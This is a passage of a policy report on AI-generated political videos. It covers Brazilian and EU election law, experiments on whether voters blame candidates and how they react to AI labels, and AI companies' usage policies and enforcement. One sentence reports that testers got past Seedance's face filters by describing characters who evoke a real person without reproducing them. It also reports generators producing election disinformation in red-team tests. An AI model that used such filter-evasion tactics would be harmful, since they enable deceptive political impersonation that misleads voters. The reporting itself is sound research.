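The court voted unanimously on March 2, 2026, to tighten these rules ahead of the October general elections (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). Three of the changes in *Resolução nº 23.755* (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, 2026) affect supporters' content.

The first is a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During this period nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. It also covers unpaid reposts and properly labelled content, so a voter who shares a labelled AI joke about the president on the eve of the election breaks the ban.

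Another change lets the judge require the defendant to prove that a video is lawful if the complainant would find it excessively difficult to show that it is manipulated. The defendant must then explain how and at which stages AI was used, and show that the information is true. A candidate who has only a finished file from a volunteer could not do this without the volunteer's help.

The third change bans campaigns from paying people to post political content on their own accounts, including through contests, rankings and prizes. Spencer Pratt's offer to pay clippers in Los Angeles would be illegal in Brazil, as would a meme contest with a cash prize. The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) said that the rule does not apply to spontaneous posts and that several civil society organisations had proposed it.

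### A football match on Instagram

A case from the 2026 presidential campaign shows how the court treats a politician who posts an unlabelled video. On June 13, Lindbergh Farias, a member of Brazil's lower house, posted an AI video on Instagram, where he had about 727,000 followers. The video showed President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's football team beating one that included Flávio Bolsonaro, who was preparing to run against Lula. The caption accused Bolsonaro's side of wanting organised crime to take over the state. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party complained to the court.

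Justice André Mendonça ordered Farias to remove the post and Instagram to take it down within 24 hours, and the full court unanimously upheld the order on August 14. According to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), Mendonça accepted that politicians may use satire and football metaphors against one another. He objected that the figures looked real and the video had no clear AI notice. He thought the joking tone did not remove the risk, because people watch short clips quickly and without context. The judges did not discuss who had made the video, and Farias's publishing it was enough for the order.

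Farias may repost the video with a clear label. The court refused the party's request to have copies blocked automatically across platforms, since this could also remove criticism and journalism about the dispute. The order is provisional, so it doesn't settle whether Farias must pay a fine. Fines for campaigning before the official period run from R$5,000 to R$25,000, or the cost of the material if that is higher. A candidate who benefits from someone else's early campaigning pays only if there is proof that they knew about it beforehand.

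This order is hard to reconcile with the ban on deepfakes. If a realistic synthetic Bolsonaro is a deepfake, a label should not make the video lawful. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but wrote that the video broke the ban as well as the labelling rule. In his view, inventing speech for someone is unlawful even if it could not mislead voters or was meant to flatter the person. *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, by the election lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes, had already criticised the same overlap. Generative AI can now create from scratch what once required altering a real video, so the two rules treat similar content differently.

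### The European Union: two laws and often no label

Two EU laws could apply to the hospital video. The first, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on political advertising, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It requires the sponsor, on whose behalf an ad appears, to say truthfully whether the ad is political and to supply accurate information. Service providers, such as agencies, must collect this information, keep records and pass it on. The publisher must label the ad, name the sponsor and link to a notice that includes the amounts paid. The label must stay in place when others share the ad.

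None of this applies to the hospital video. The regulation does not cover political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. This protection might be weaker for a volunteer who is generally active in campaigning, because the drafters list such activity as a relevant factor. But the transparency rules also exclude content that a user uploads to a platform if nobody pays for its distribution and no third party has paid the user. This exclusion also covers the candidate's free repost. A campaign's own unpaid posts can still count as political advertising, as the rights group Liberties (2025) observed, but only the regulation's rules on using personal data to target voters apply to them.

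The other law is Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose it. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the act, but this duty began on August 2, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). The duty falls on the "deployer," meaning whoever uses the AI system under their own authority, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional.

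The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not require anyone to label the hospital video. The candidate is not a deployer, because people who only spread AI content made by others had no authority over the system that made it. The commission encourages professionals who share such content to inform viewers, but does not require it. The volunteer is exempt because the commission counts deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and post on social media as personal use.

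That example reverses the commission's earlier position. According to a blog post, *EU Guidelines for Article 50 of the AI Act* (2026), the May draft did not treat a deepfake as purely personal once someone had made it publicly available. Under the draft, the volunteer would have had to label the video, and the label would probably have stayed on when the candidate reposted it. The final guidelines, adopted in July, are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could still read the exemption more narrowly.

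The exemption ends if the volunteer acts on behalf of the campaign or under its authority. The campaign then has the duty. For larger businesses, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Simply asking a volunteer for content may not be enough to shift the duty to the campaign. The commission says that a company that orders an ad, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. A campaign that asks a volunteer for "something about the hospital" could argue that it isn't a deployer either.

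The AI company must separately put a machine-readable mark in the files its system produces. Older systems had until December 2, 2026, to comply. Viewers cannot see the mark, so it does not replace a label, but a platform could use it to add one.

### What changes when the candidate pays

The table applies each system to the hospital video.

| What happens | Britain | Brazil | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
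| The volunteer posts it unpaid | No duty | Illegal deepfake | No duty |
| The candidate reposts it for free | The candidate's imprint | Illegal deepfake; the candidate risks losing the candidacy | No duty |
| The candidate pays a platform to promote it | The candidate's imprint | Illegal deepfake | The platform labels it as a political ad and names the candidate; no AI label |
| The candidate pays the volunteer to post it | An imprint, probably naming both | Illegal, as would be paying for a genuine video | A political ad label naming the candidate, and probably an AI label from the volunteer |

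Payment matters most in the EU. A volunteer who accepts money to post the video becomes a provider of political advertising and cannot easily claim to be acting in a purely personal capacity. In a US federal race, neither the creator nor the campaign would have to tell viewers about the payment.

### What each approach costs

Britain's imprint rule places little burden on speakers. Candidates have to publish an address, which can be a PO box, and private individuals who don't advertise are exempt. The rule is also fairly simple to enforce, because anyone can see that an imprint is missing and the candidate is easy to find. Breaking the rule is an offence, but following the guidance is a defence (Nicholson, 2023, *Digital Imprints*).

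The rule's weakness is that it leaves out some campaigners. Small campaign groups that have not registered with the Electoral Commission can post AI videos without an imprint, except in Scotland, where the rules already cover them, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026). The UK government plans to extend the duty to these groups in the rest of the UK but keep individuals exempt. It also wants to raise the maximum fine the commission can impose from £20,000 to £500,000, according to Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill*.

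Brazil's approach helps the rival most, because a court can order the hospital video taken down before people vote. It also restricts the most speech. Candidates may not use an AI copy of their own voice, even to deliver their own words, and in the last three days before the vote ordinary voters may not share new satire that uses a politician's face, even if it is clearly labelled. The system depends on specialised courts that can handle many complaints quickly. Azevedo analysed 101 regional electoral court rulings on deepfakes from the 2024 municipal elections alone.

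The EU places almost no restrictions on volunteers, but its advertising rules have affected campaigns that want to pay for ads. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in 2025, citing the new regulation. The communication scholar Claes de Vreese told Euronews (2025) that this could hurt smaller parties and lesser-known candidates, who lack the followers to spread their message for free. Another expert, Luise Quaritsch, said politicians might feel more pressure to post polarising content that does well without payment. The transparency rules do not cover such unpaid posts.

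Enforcement is harder in the EU than in Britain because the duty depends on facts that viewers cannot see. Anyone can complain to a national authority about the unlabelled hospital video. But to act against the campaign, the authority would have to show that the volunteer was working under the campaign's direction, and most of the evidence would be in private messages, as it is in American coordination cases.

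## Whom do voters blame for what supporters make?

A campaign that breaks no rule by sharing a supporter's video can still lose votes if people hold the candidate responsible. No published experiment appears to have tested whether voters blame the candidate in such cases. The closest evidence comes from experiments on outside groups' attack ads, mostly done before generative AI, and from newer experiments on AI labels.

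### Attack ads by outside groups

An attack ad can hurt the candidate behind it as well as its target, because some viewers think less of a candidate who attacks. Political scientists call this backlash. After *Citizens United* allowed outside groups to spend without limit, researchers asked whether a group could run attack ads without causing backlash against the candidate it favored.

In *Assessing Accountability in a Post-Citizens United Era* (2012), Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov compared attack ads from candidates with attack ads from independent groups that viewers had never heard of. The favored candidate suffered less backlash when an unknown group sponsored the ad.

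Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence?*, ran three experiments in which everyone saw the same negative ad but the sponsor shown varied. Candidates benefited when a party or, especially, a group did their "dirty work." According to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, viewers rated the candidate worst when they thought the candidate had sponsored the ad and best when they thought an outside group had. Dowling and Wichowsky think the most likely reason is that many voters don't connect a candidate with ads that parties and groups sponsor.

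*Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up experiment with 2,020 people recruited online. Participants were told about an invented state senate race between Mike Erickson, the incumbent, and James Cook. They rated both men on a five-point scale, watched a professionally made ad attacking Erickson, and rated them again. Only the notice at the end of the ad varied, naming Cook, an invented group called USA Forward, or nobody as the sponsor.

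The choice of sponsor mattered, but much less than the attack itself. Every version of the ad cut Erickson's rating by more than one point, and only 16 percent of participants said they would vote for him. The ad did the least damage when Cook was the sponsor. It was no less effective with the usual notice for an outside group, which stated that no candidate had authorized the ad, than with no notice.

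When the notice named USA Forward's top donors and the millions they had given, Erickson kept about as much support as when Cook ran the ad himself. The evidence is modest, because support with this notice was significantly higher than with only one other version, in which the group admitted hiding its donors. The donor notice also left out the sentence saying that no candidate had authorized the ad, which may account for part of the difference. The participants were online volunteers paid 40 cents each to judge fictional candidates.

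### Why a campaign might leave attacks to supporters

The maker of an AI clip is as unfamiliar to most viewers as the group USA Forward. If the results for groups also apply to supporters, a candidate gains by letting supporters post the harshest attacks on their own accounts without getting involved, because the opponent's rating still falls and few viewers blame the candidate. The clips also cost the campaign nothing, whereas a super PAC has to raise the money for its ads.

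A repost could undo some of this advantage. Candidates escape blame for what supporting groups make because viewers don't connect the two, but a repost puts the candidate's name above the video. Spencer Pratt's million followers saw the Los Angeles clips on his own account. On this reasoning, a cautious campaign would repost flattering videos, such as the one of Pratt as Batman, but not cruel ones.

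But a repost also shows viewers that someone else made the clip, and they may treat the candidate as someone passing on a joke. Supporters may also be more persuasive than groups, because a volunteer appears sincere while USA Forward's name suggests money. Xavier Becerra's campaign made the sincerity argument for relying on unpaid creators. If that apparent sincerity is what persuades viewers, learning that the campaign had paid the creator might hurt as much as learning about a group's donors did in 2016. This is a guess by analogy, since the donor experiment involved a super PAC-style group, not an individual.

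### What AI labels do to trust

Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy ran an early test of AI labels before the 2024 election. About 1,000 people watched ads for fictional candidates, some with a label and some without, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The researchers based the labels on Michigan and Florida laws. The Michigan label warned that the video showed speech or conduct that did not occur, and the Florida label stated that generative AI had created all or part of it.

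Candidates lost trust when ads they ran carried an AI label. On attack ads, the label lowered viewers' opinion of the attacker more than their opinion of the person attacked. "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI," said Scott Brennen, who led the research team, in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) Foundation, part of the consultants' trade association, found that viewers directed their distrust at the message. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the study used a mock ad in which a candidate for mayor praises himself and criticizes his opponent. One version contained no AI content, and the other had the same script but an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Different viewers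 saw each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," and recorded their reactions as they watched.

Approval of the message dropped sharply when the notice appeared, even for the ad that contained no AI content. Viewers also paid closer attention at that point and looked at the ad more critically. Notices in large type reduced trust, while many people did not notice those in small type. Viewers who knew the technology well reacted less strongly. The association's advocacy director, Julie Sweet, called the result "a penalty on trust and credibility and believability." Campaigns & Elections gave no figure for the drop, so the result is hard to compare with New York University's.

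Consultants make their living from ads, so they have an interest in showing that labels do harm. Still, regulators have taken the study seriously. Silver, the FPPC's chair, told Campaigns & Elections in August 2026 that it showed how label rules affect speech, because the label was "becoming an intermediary between the recipient and the speaker." He still considered transparency the priority in campaigns.

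Research outside politics has produced similar results. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. A campaign that adds "made with AI" to its caption when sharing a supporter's clip may therefore lose trust because of a tool that someone else used.

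Campaigns therefore have a reason to avoid labels besides the trouble of adding them, and California doesn't require one when a campaign reposts what a supporter has already published. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studied the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns rarely disclosed it. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, one in five Republican consultants said it would be ethical to make an entire ad with AI and not tell the public, compared with 11 percent of Democratic and 6 percent of nonpartisan consultants.

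### When labels and deception make little difference

Other experiments have found no penalty. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about its author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The AI label did not significantly change that, although nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it. Older readers, however, responded worse to the AI label than to the human one.

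The difference may come from what people were judging. Readers can weigh an argument about student-athletes without trusting its author, but a candidate who runs an ad is asking viewers for their trust. The format may also matter, since these messages were text, while both the New York University researchers and the consultants used video.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) tested whether deceptive uses of AI make real parties less popular. They divided 4,451 Republicans, Democrats and independents into three groups. One read about deceptive uses of AI by Democrats, another read about deceptive uses by Republicans, and the control group read nothing. People strongly disapproved of deception, but neither party's favorability dropped significantly, even among its opponents. Respondents did become more supportive of strict AI regulation,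 including a complete ban on AI development.

This is consistent with the New York University result. Most Americans already have firm views of the two parties, but the study's participants knew the fictional candidates only from the ad and its label. Voters' views of candidates for county judge or mayor, who appeared in several of the best-known supporter-made clips of 2026, are probably somewhere in between. A label or a scandal might therefore hurt these candidates more than it would hurt a national party.

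Voters can also react to the use of AI before they see any content. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain about campaign contact by a person or a chatbot. Respondents trusted the organization behind a chatbot less, even though none had talked to one for the study. A campaign that shares AI videos might face a similar reaction, but a video replaces a film crew rather than the human conversation many people expect from politics.

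An AI label can make people distrust the attacker and still leave them disliking the person shown. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that viewers who know a scene is synthetic may still feel worse about the politician in it.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tested a clip that a supporter made and a candidate reposted. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe no such experiment in their November 2026 review of research on AI in campaigns. The experiments on groups varied the sponsor but did not use AI, while the label experiments used AI but named the candidate's own campaign as the sponsor.

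A suitable experiment would use one realistic AI attack clip and two fictional candidates for local office. Participants would rate both candidates on a five-point scale, see the clip in one of four versions of a social media post, and rate the candidates again.

| What viewers see | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The candidate's campaign made and posted the clip | Backlash when the candidate is plainly responsible |
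| A supporter posted it, and the candidate did nothing | Whether a supporter's attack spares the candidate, as a group's does |
| A supporter posted it, and the candidate reposted it | Whether a repost brings blame |
| The campaign uploaded the file and credited "a supporter" | Whether the credit works as an excuse |

Each form would appear with and without an AI label, and a control group would see no clip, making nine groups. The main outcome would be the candidate's net gain, which is the opponent's loss minus the candidate's own. Suppose the opponent loses 0.8 points and the candidate loses 0.3 when the campaign makes the clip, for a net gain of 0.5. If the opponent still loses 0.8 when the campaign reposts a supporter's clip but the candidate loses only 0.1, the net gain is 0.7, so having a supporter make the clip adds 0.2 points to the net gain.

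An experiment would need about 700 people per group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.15-point difference between two groups, assuming the measure has a standard deviation of one point. With nine groups, it would need about 6,300 people, more than any single experiment described above included.

Participants should also say who they think made the clip and who is responsible for it. Their answers would separate people who blame the candidate for reposting it but vote the same way from people who didn't notice the repost. Finally, participants should read a short news report that the clip was fake and that the campaign had blamed a supporter, then rate the candidates a third time. Daniel Wong's campaign ran into trouble only once people questioned its video, and a study that measured only reactions to the clip would miss that kind of backlash.

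### Do AI ads change votes?

All these ratings come from people who watched or read what researchers gave them and answered questions soon afterward. In an actual campaign, voters scroll past a clip, see replies to it and hear from the other side. Even the change of almost 10 points in the policy experiment is weak evidence of how many people would vote differently weeks later.

Field evidence suggests smaller effects. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analyzed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with the result stated in its title. Neither study tested AI videos of candidates, so they give reason to expect small effects from such videos but don't prove there are none.

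Harmful fakes may also reach few people. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) examined 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit and classified 5.9 percent of election-related images as deepfakes. Most were harmless or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones drew 0.1 percent of all views on X. A single clip could still matter in a small race, where a few thousand views may reach a large share of the voters.

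Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) argue in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that researchers know little about that impact because data are limited and political ads are poorly disclosed. AI did not have the catastrophic effect on the 2024 election that many people had predicted, but they caution against firm conclusions. Candidates sometimes draw their own conclusions, and Gueorguieva and colleagues note that one in Louisiana named a deepfake ad among the reasons for losing a race for mayor.

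Derrick Van Orden and Pratt both lost in 2026 after posting AI videos, but a single election result cannot show whether either man would have done better or worse without them.

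## What do AI companies' rules forbid, and whom do they bind?

An AI company can forbid a supporter to make a political video with its model, but its rules don't bind a campaign that reposts the video. The company can close the supporter's account for breaking its usage policy, but the video stays online wherever people have shared it.

OpenAI and Midjourney restrict campaign content even when it is honest, while Anthropic, Google and xAI mostly object to deception.

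### The policies in force in December 2026

The table draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and its help article on the campaign rule, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. The other rows come from Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* and SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026). xAI, the maker of Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI.

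| Company | Date of policy | Campaigning | Impersonation | Voter targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 20, 2026 | Bans "political campaigning," defined as scaled messaging | Bans impersonation, and using a likeness without consent where this "could confuse authenticity" | Bans using its services to decide who gets which campaign message |
| Anthropic | November 12, 2026 | Allowed unless deceptive | Bans content falsely appearing to come from a real candidate, including "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic" | No specific ban |
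| Google | December 17, 2024 | No specific ban | Bans impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | No specific ban |
| SpaceXSI | August 14, 2026 | No specific ban | Bans "deceptively impersonating a real person" | No specific ban |
| Midjourney | Undated | Bans images "for political campaigns" | Bans using images of real people to harass, defame or harm | No specific ban |

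The OpenAI and Anthropic texts took effect after the November 3 election, so earlier versions applied to supporters who used the companies' models during the midterms. This makes little difference for OpenAI, because a November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* has the same wording on campaigning.

Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited soliciting votes, donations or public support for a political entity. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that this blanket approach had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 15, 2025, Anthropic prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved voter and campaign targeting.

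The 2026 version also dropped the rule on targeting. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that this rule had barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data." A consultant may now ask Claude for one letter to retired teachers and another to young parents. But Anthropic still bars automated messages to voters at scale that conceal that they are artificial, and tracking people's online activities without their consent.

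### Rules about campaigning

OpenAI's campaign rule depends on how someone uses the model, whether or not the message is true. It covers "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and the support can be implied. The rule applies to all users, not only official campaigns. OpenAI says this is because the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

A candidate may therefore use ChatGPT to summarize polls, plan events or draft a speech to deliver in person, but not to write emails tailored to different groups of voters, even if a staff member checks every one.

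The rule is less clear for a supporter who makes a single clip. One satirical image posted to 200 followers is not "scaled" in any ordinary sense, and OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that produces messages in bulk or automates their distribution. But its list of prohibited uses includes creating posts, with no minimum number. The list is more naturally read as illustrating the definition, so a supporter's one honest clip is probably allowed. If a campaign then reposts the clip to a million people, the supporter still hasn't produced anything in bulk.

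Fake endorsements and testimonials are on the same list. Daniel Wong's video in Fort Bend County would raise the question of a fake endorsement if its maker used an OpenAI model, which isn't known. The maker could answer, as Wong's campaign did, that the supporters were real.

Midjourney has a shorter and stricter rule that bars everyone from using its image generator for political campaigns or "to try to influence the outcome of an election." A hobbyist who makes one flattering portrait of a mayor for a campaign poster breaks this rule, but a blogger who makes the same portrait to illustrate an article does not. The company usually can't tell them apart, because both could submit the same request.

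### Rules about what the content shows

Google's policy allows campaigning but bans deceptive uses. It bars undisclosed impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off generated content as purely human work, in each case when done "in order to deceive." Google may make exceptions for artistic work, and Charlie Curran's Batman film would probably be allowed as satire.

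The rules for Grok have become more detailed. In the January 2025 version, xAI (2025) banned defamation and violations of privacy or publicity rights, and told users not to mislead people about the source of Grok's output. The August 2026 version also forbids deceptive impersonation, fabricated endorsements, removing watermarks and portraying a person "in a false light."

This last ban goes further than the law in states without a false-light claim, such as Texas and Florida, because Grok users there have agreed by contract not to portray people that way. A person shown in such a video probably couldn't enforce the contract, because she isn't a party to it, but she can report the video to the company. Derrick Van Orden's video of a synthetic Rebecca Cooke promising corruption went up on August 4, ten days before these terms took effect.

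Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its ban on impersonation. Claude is mainly a text model, so the policy matters most to video makers when they use Claude to write scripts. A creator can write a fake confession with one company's model, generate the candidate's face with another's and clone the voice with a third's. Each company then sees only part of the work and may not see the part that makes it deceptive.

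Curran uses Seedance, a video generator made by ByteDance. ByteDance's video editor, CapCut, blocks users from putting pictures of real faces into Seedance 2.0, and the output carries an invisible watermark, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. But outside providers also sell access to the model. One charges $0.30 per second of video, or about $30 for a film as long as Curran's 99-second one, before any discarded takes. The block on faces applies to CapCut, so a supporter who uses another provider may not encounter it.

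Filters can stop people who never read the contract terms, but they have gaps. The Next Web (2026) reported that testers got past Seedance's filters by describing characters who evoke a real person without exactly reproducing them, which is often enough for political satire.

### Rules about the customer and the client

Meta barred political advertisers from using its generative AI tools to make ads, according to Cointelegraph's *Meta bans usage of generative AI ad creation tools for political advertisers*. This kind of rule depends on who the customer is, so it doesn't stop a supporter who isn't buying political ads from making a clip. It also doesn't stop a campaign from uploading an ad made with another company's tools. Meta later added bans on practices such as social scoring and predictive policing to its AI terms, Somantix Ledger reported, but those changes come from the EU's AI Act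 and don't concern campaigns.

Google also clarified in November 2026 that advertisers may not use AI to impersonate public figures, even if they disclose it, according to *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* (Schwartz, 2026). This could affect a campaign that pays to promote a supporter's clip, though Google put the rule among its policies on unacceptable business practices, which suggests that it was aimed more at scams than at satire.

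Few of the rules depend on whom the user is working for. The clearest one that does is Anthropic's ban on using its products to "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence public opinion. Suppose a candidate for the US House pays a creator to post a video, and the creator writes the script with Claude. Federal law doesn't require the creator to disclose the payment, but staying silent may break Anthropic's contract, at least if the creator also poses as a fan who got the idea alone. It is less clear whether silence alone is intentional concealment.

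OpenAI's restrictions on using its models to train competing ones apply "whether you perform the work yourself, for another party," or through someone acting for you. Its campaign rule has no such wording. A consultant who makes campaign messages for a client is still bound as a user, but nothing extends the duty to the client.

OpenAI's 2026 update also added an approval requirement for "model-access intermediary" services, which give other people direct access to the company's models. This has little to do with political intermediaries. An agency that uses ChatGPT to make campaign material doesn't need approval under this rule, because it isn't giving the campaign access to the model.

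### Why a repost falls outside the contract

Anthropic's policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products, including people who use Claude through another company's app. If a supporter uses Claude to make a file and emails it to a campaign, the policy covers the supporter but not a staff member who only posts the file online.

Even if the staff member has an account with the same company for other work, that makes little difference, because posting a file on Instagram is not a use of the model that produced it. SpaceXSI's wording is broader, since it also restricts what people do with "Outputs." A campaign with a Grok subscription could conceivably break that rule by sharing someone else's Grok video, but the rule probably makes users responsible only for outputs they generated themselves. A campaign that never accepted the terms is not bound under either reading.

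A company that finds a violation can warn the supporter, slow or limit the account, or close it. Anthropic used to take these steps only when it had learned of a violation, but it may now act when it suspects one. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a gentler process that starts by notifying the user and gets stricter with repeated violations. These steps don't remove a video from a campaign's page. X is unusual because the same business can act against both the Grok account and the post.

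Downloadable models weaken this form of control further, because anyone can run one on their own computer and the developer has no account to suspend.

### The chatbot for Dean Phillips

Companies have had more success against intermediaries, because an intermediary often holds the account. Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota, challenged Joe Biden for the 2024 presidential nomination. A super PAC supporting him had the start-up Delphi build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology and imitated Phillips in conversations with voters. OpenAI updated its policies on January 10, 2024. Later that month it barred Delphi from its platform, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

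The bot told users that it was not the real Phillips, but it was still shut down because OpenAI prohibited campaigning with its tools, with or without a disclosure. Delphi could have complied much more easily with a rule like Google's, which prohibits deception.

OpenAI penalized the developer. The super PAC, which had paid for the bot and stood to benefit from it, could still look for another supplier, and The Verge reported that it planned to try again with an open-source model. OpenAI took no action against Phillips's own campaign, which was legally separate from the super PAC.

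### The Biden robocall

Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to clone Biden's voice. Carpenter used software from the voice company ElevenLabs. He said that the job took less than 20 minutes and that he hadn't known how Kramer would use the recording. Two days before the January 23 primary, thousands of voters heard the cloned voice tell them to save their vote for November.

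| Participant | Part in the calls | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer | Ordered the recording and arranged the calls | A $6 million federal fine; a jury acquitted him of all state charges |
| Carpenter | Made the recording | No criminal charges |
| Lingo Telecom | Transmitted the calls | Agreed to pay $1 million |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice software | Suspended the account that made the recording; no penalty |
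| Phillips's campaign | Had hired Kramer for other work | No penalty |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, based its fine on the calls' false display of a number belonging to a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Federal law prohibits falsifying caller ID to cause harm. Lingo's settlement concerned its failure to verify the caller's number. Neither penalty depended on the cloned voice. The FCC did not confirm until after the calls that its restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls cover AI.

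New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but said he wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 counts. The verdict doesn't establish that such calls are legal elsewhere, but it shows how hard it can be to convict even a person who admits arranging them.

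Phillips's campaign had paid Kramer to help get the candidate onto ballots in other states. The campaign denied knowing about the calls and condemned them, and Kramer said he had acted alone. ElevenLabs could act only against Carpenter's account, which it closed within days, after the calls had gone out. The closure did not affect Kramer, the consultant who had ordered the recording, or anyone he worked for.

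### The Philippine marketing firm

In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning a group of ChatGPT accounts tied to Comm&Sense, a marketing firm in the Philippines. The users had generated large numbers of short comments in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Many praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or attacked Vice President Sara Duterte. The comments appeared under TikTok and Facebook posts as if ordinary people had written them, but attracted little genuine engagement.

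This was the bulk messaging that OpenAI's campaign rule describes, and its pattern made it detectable. A company can see one customer asking for hundreds of similar comments, but it learns much less from a supporter's request for one film. OpenAI identified the agency but not a client, so the report doesn't show whether any politician or party had ordered the work.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes similar operations, in which state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The new policy forbids users to sell deceptive campaigns as a service or build tools for them, so a firm could lose its account for doing either, even before it had a political client.

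### How often the tools refuse

Outside tests have found that image and video generators often make content that their rules appear to prohibit, though most published figures are old for such a fast-moving field. In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked four image generators for election disinformation. The generators produced it in 41 percent of attempts, and Midjourney in 65 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics*. The pictures included Joe Biden in a hospital bed, Donald Trump in a jail cell and a box of discarded ballots.

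Midjourney, whose tool had been used to make fake news photographs, responded with a broad block that also stopped harmless requests. When Associated Press reporters asked that March for "Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach," they got a warning, and a second attempt set off an abuse alert, according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*. The company's chief executive, David Holz, called the change temporary and conceded that "this moderation stuff is kind of hard."

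In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked OpenAI's Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims, not all of them about elections. Sora 2 produced convincing videos for 16 of the claims, including one that showed an election official in Moldova destroying ballots.

These tests show what a determined user can get, not how often people try. They also measure only refusals of false content, but OpenAI and Midjourney restrict honest campaign material too, so a tool that refuses every fake ballot could still make campaign posters.

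Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week in 2026 and found that requests violating its election rules made up about 0.002 percent (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). That is about five conversations if the share refers to the whole sample. The company sampled its consumer app, where people mostly write text, so the figure doesn't show how often people misuse video generators. It also depends on what Anthropic could recognize as a violation from the conversation alone. Someone who asks for 30 seconds of dialogue in which a mayor confesses to taking bribes could be writing a play, and Anthropic would not see whether a campaign post used the dialogue.

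## How should those rules treat people between the model and the campaign?

Political intermediaries range from a volunteer who makes one clip at home to an agency that produces all of a candidate's advertising. Some have their own account with the AI company, while others, such as the start-up behind Dean Phillips's chatbot, build software that a political group uses. The company can base its rules for intermediaries on who the customer is, whom the customer works for, what the content shows, how much of it there is, or what happens to the file afterward.

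Suppose a hobbyist, a volunteer, a creator, a consultancy and a campaign staffer each use the same video generator to make a realistic clip of a mayor promising to sell the city's parks, a promise she never made. The hobbyist acts alone. The volunteer makes the clip because the rival campaign's manager asked for it, and the creator makes it because that campaign paid $800. The consultancy makes it for the campaign along with 300 variations. The staffer is not an intermediary but is useful for comparison.

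### What the company can see

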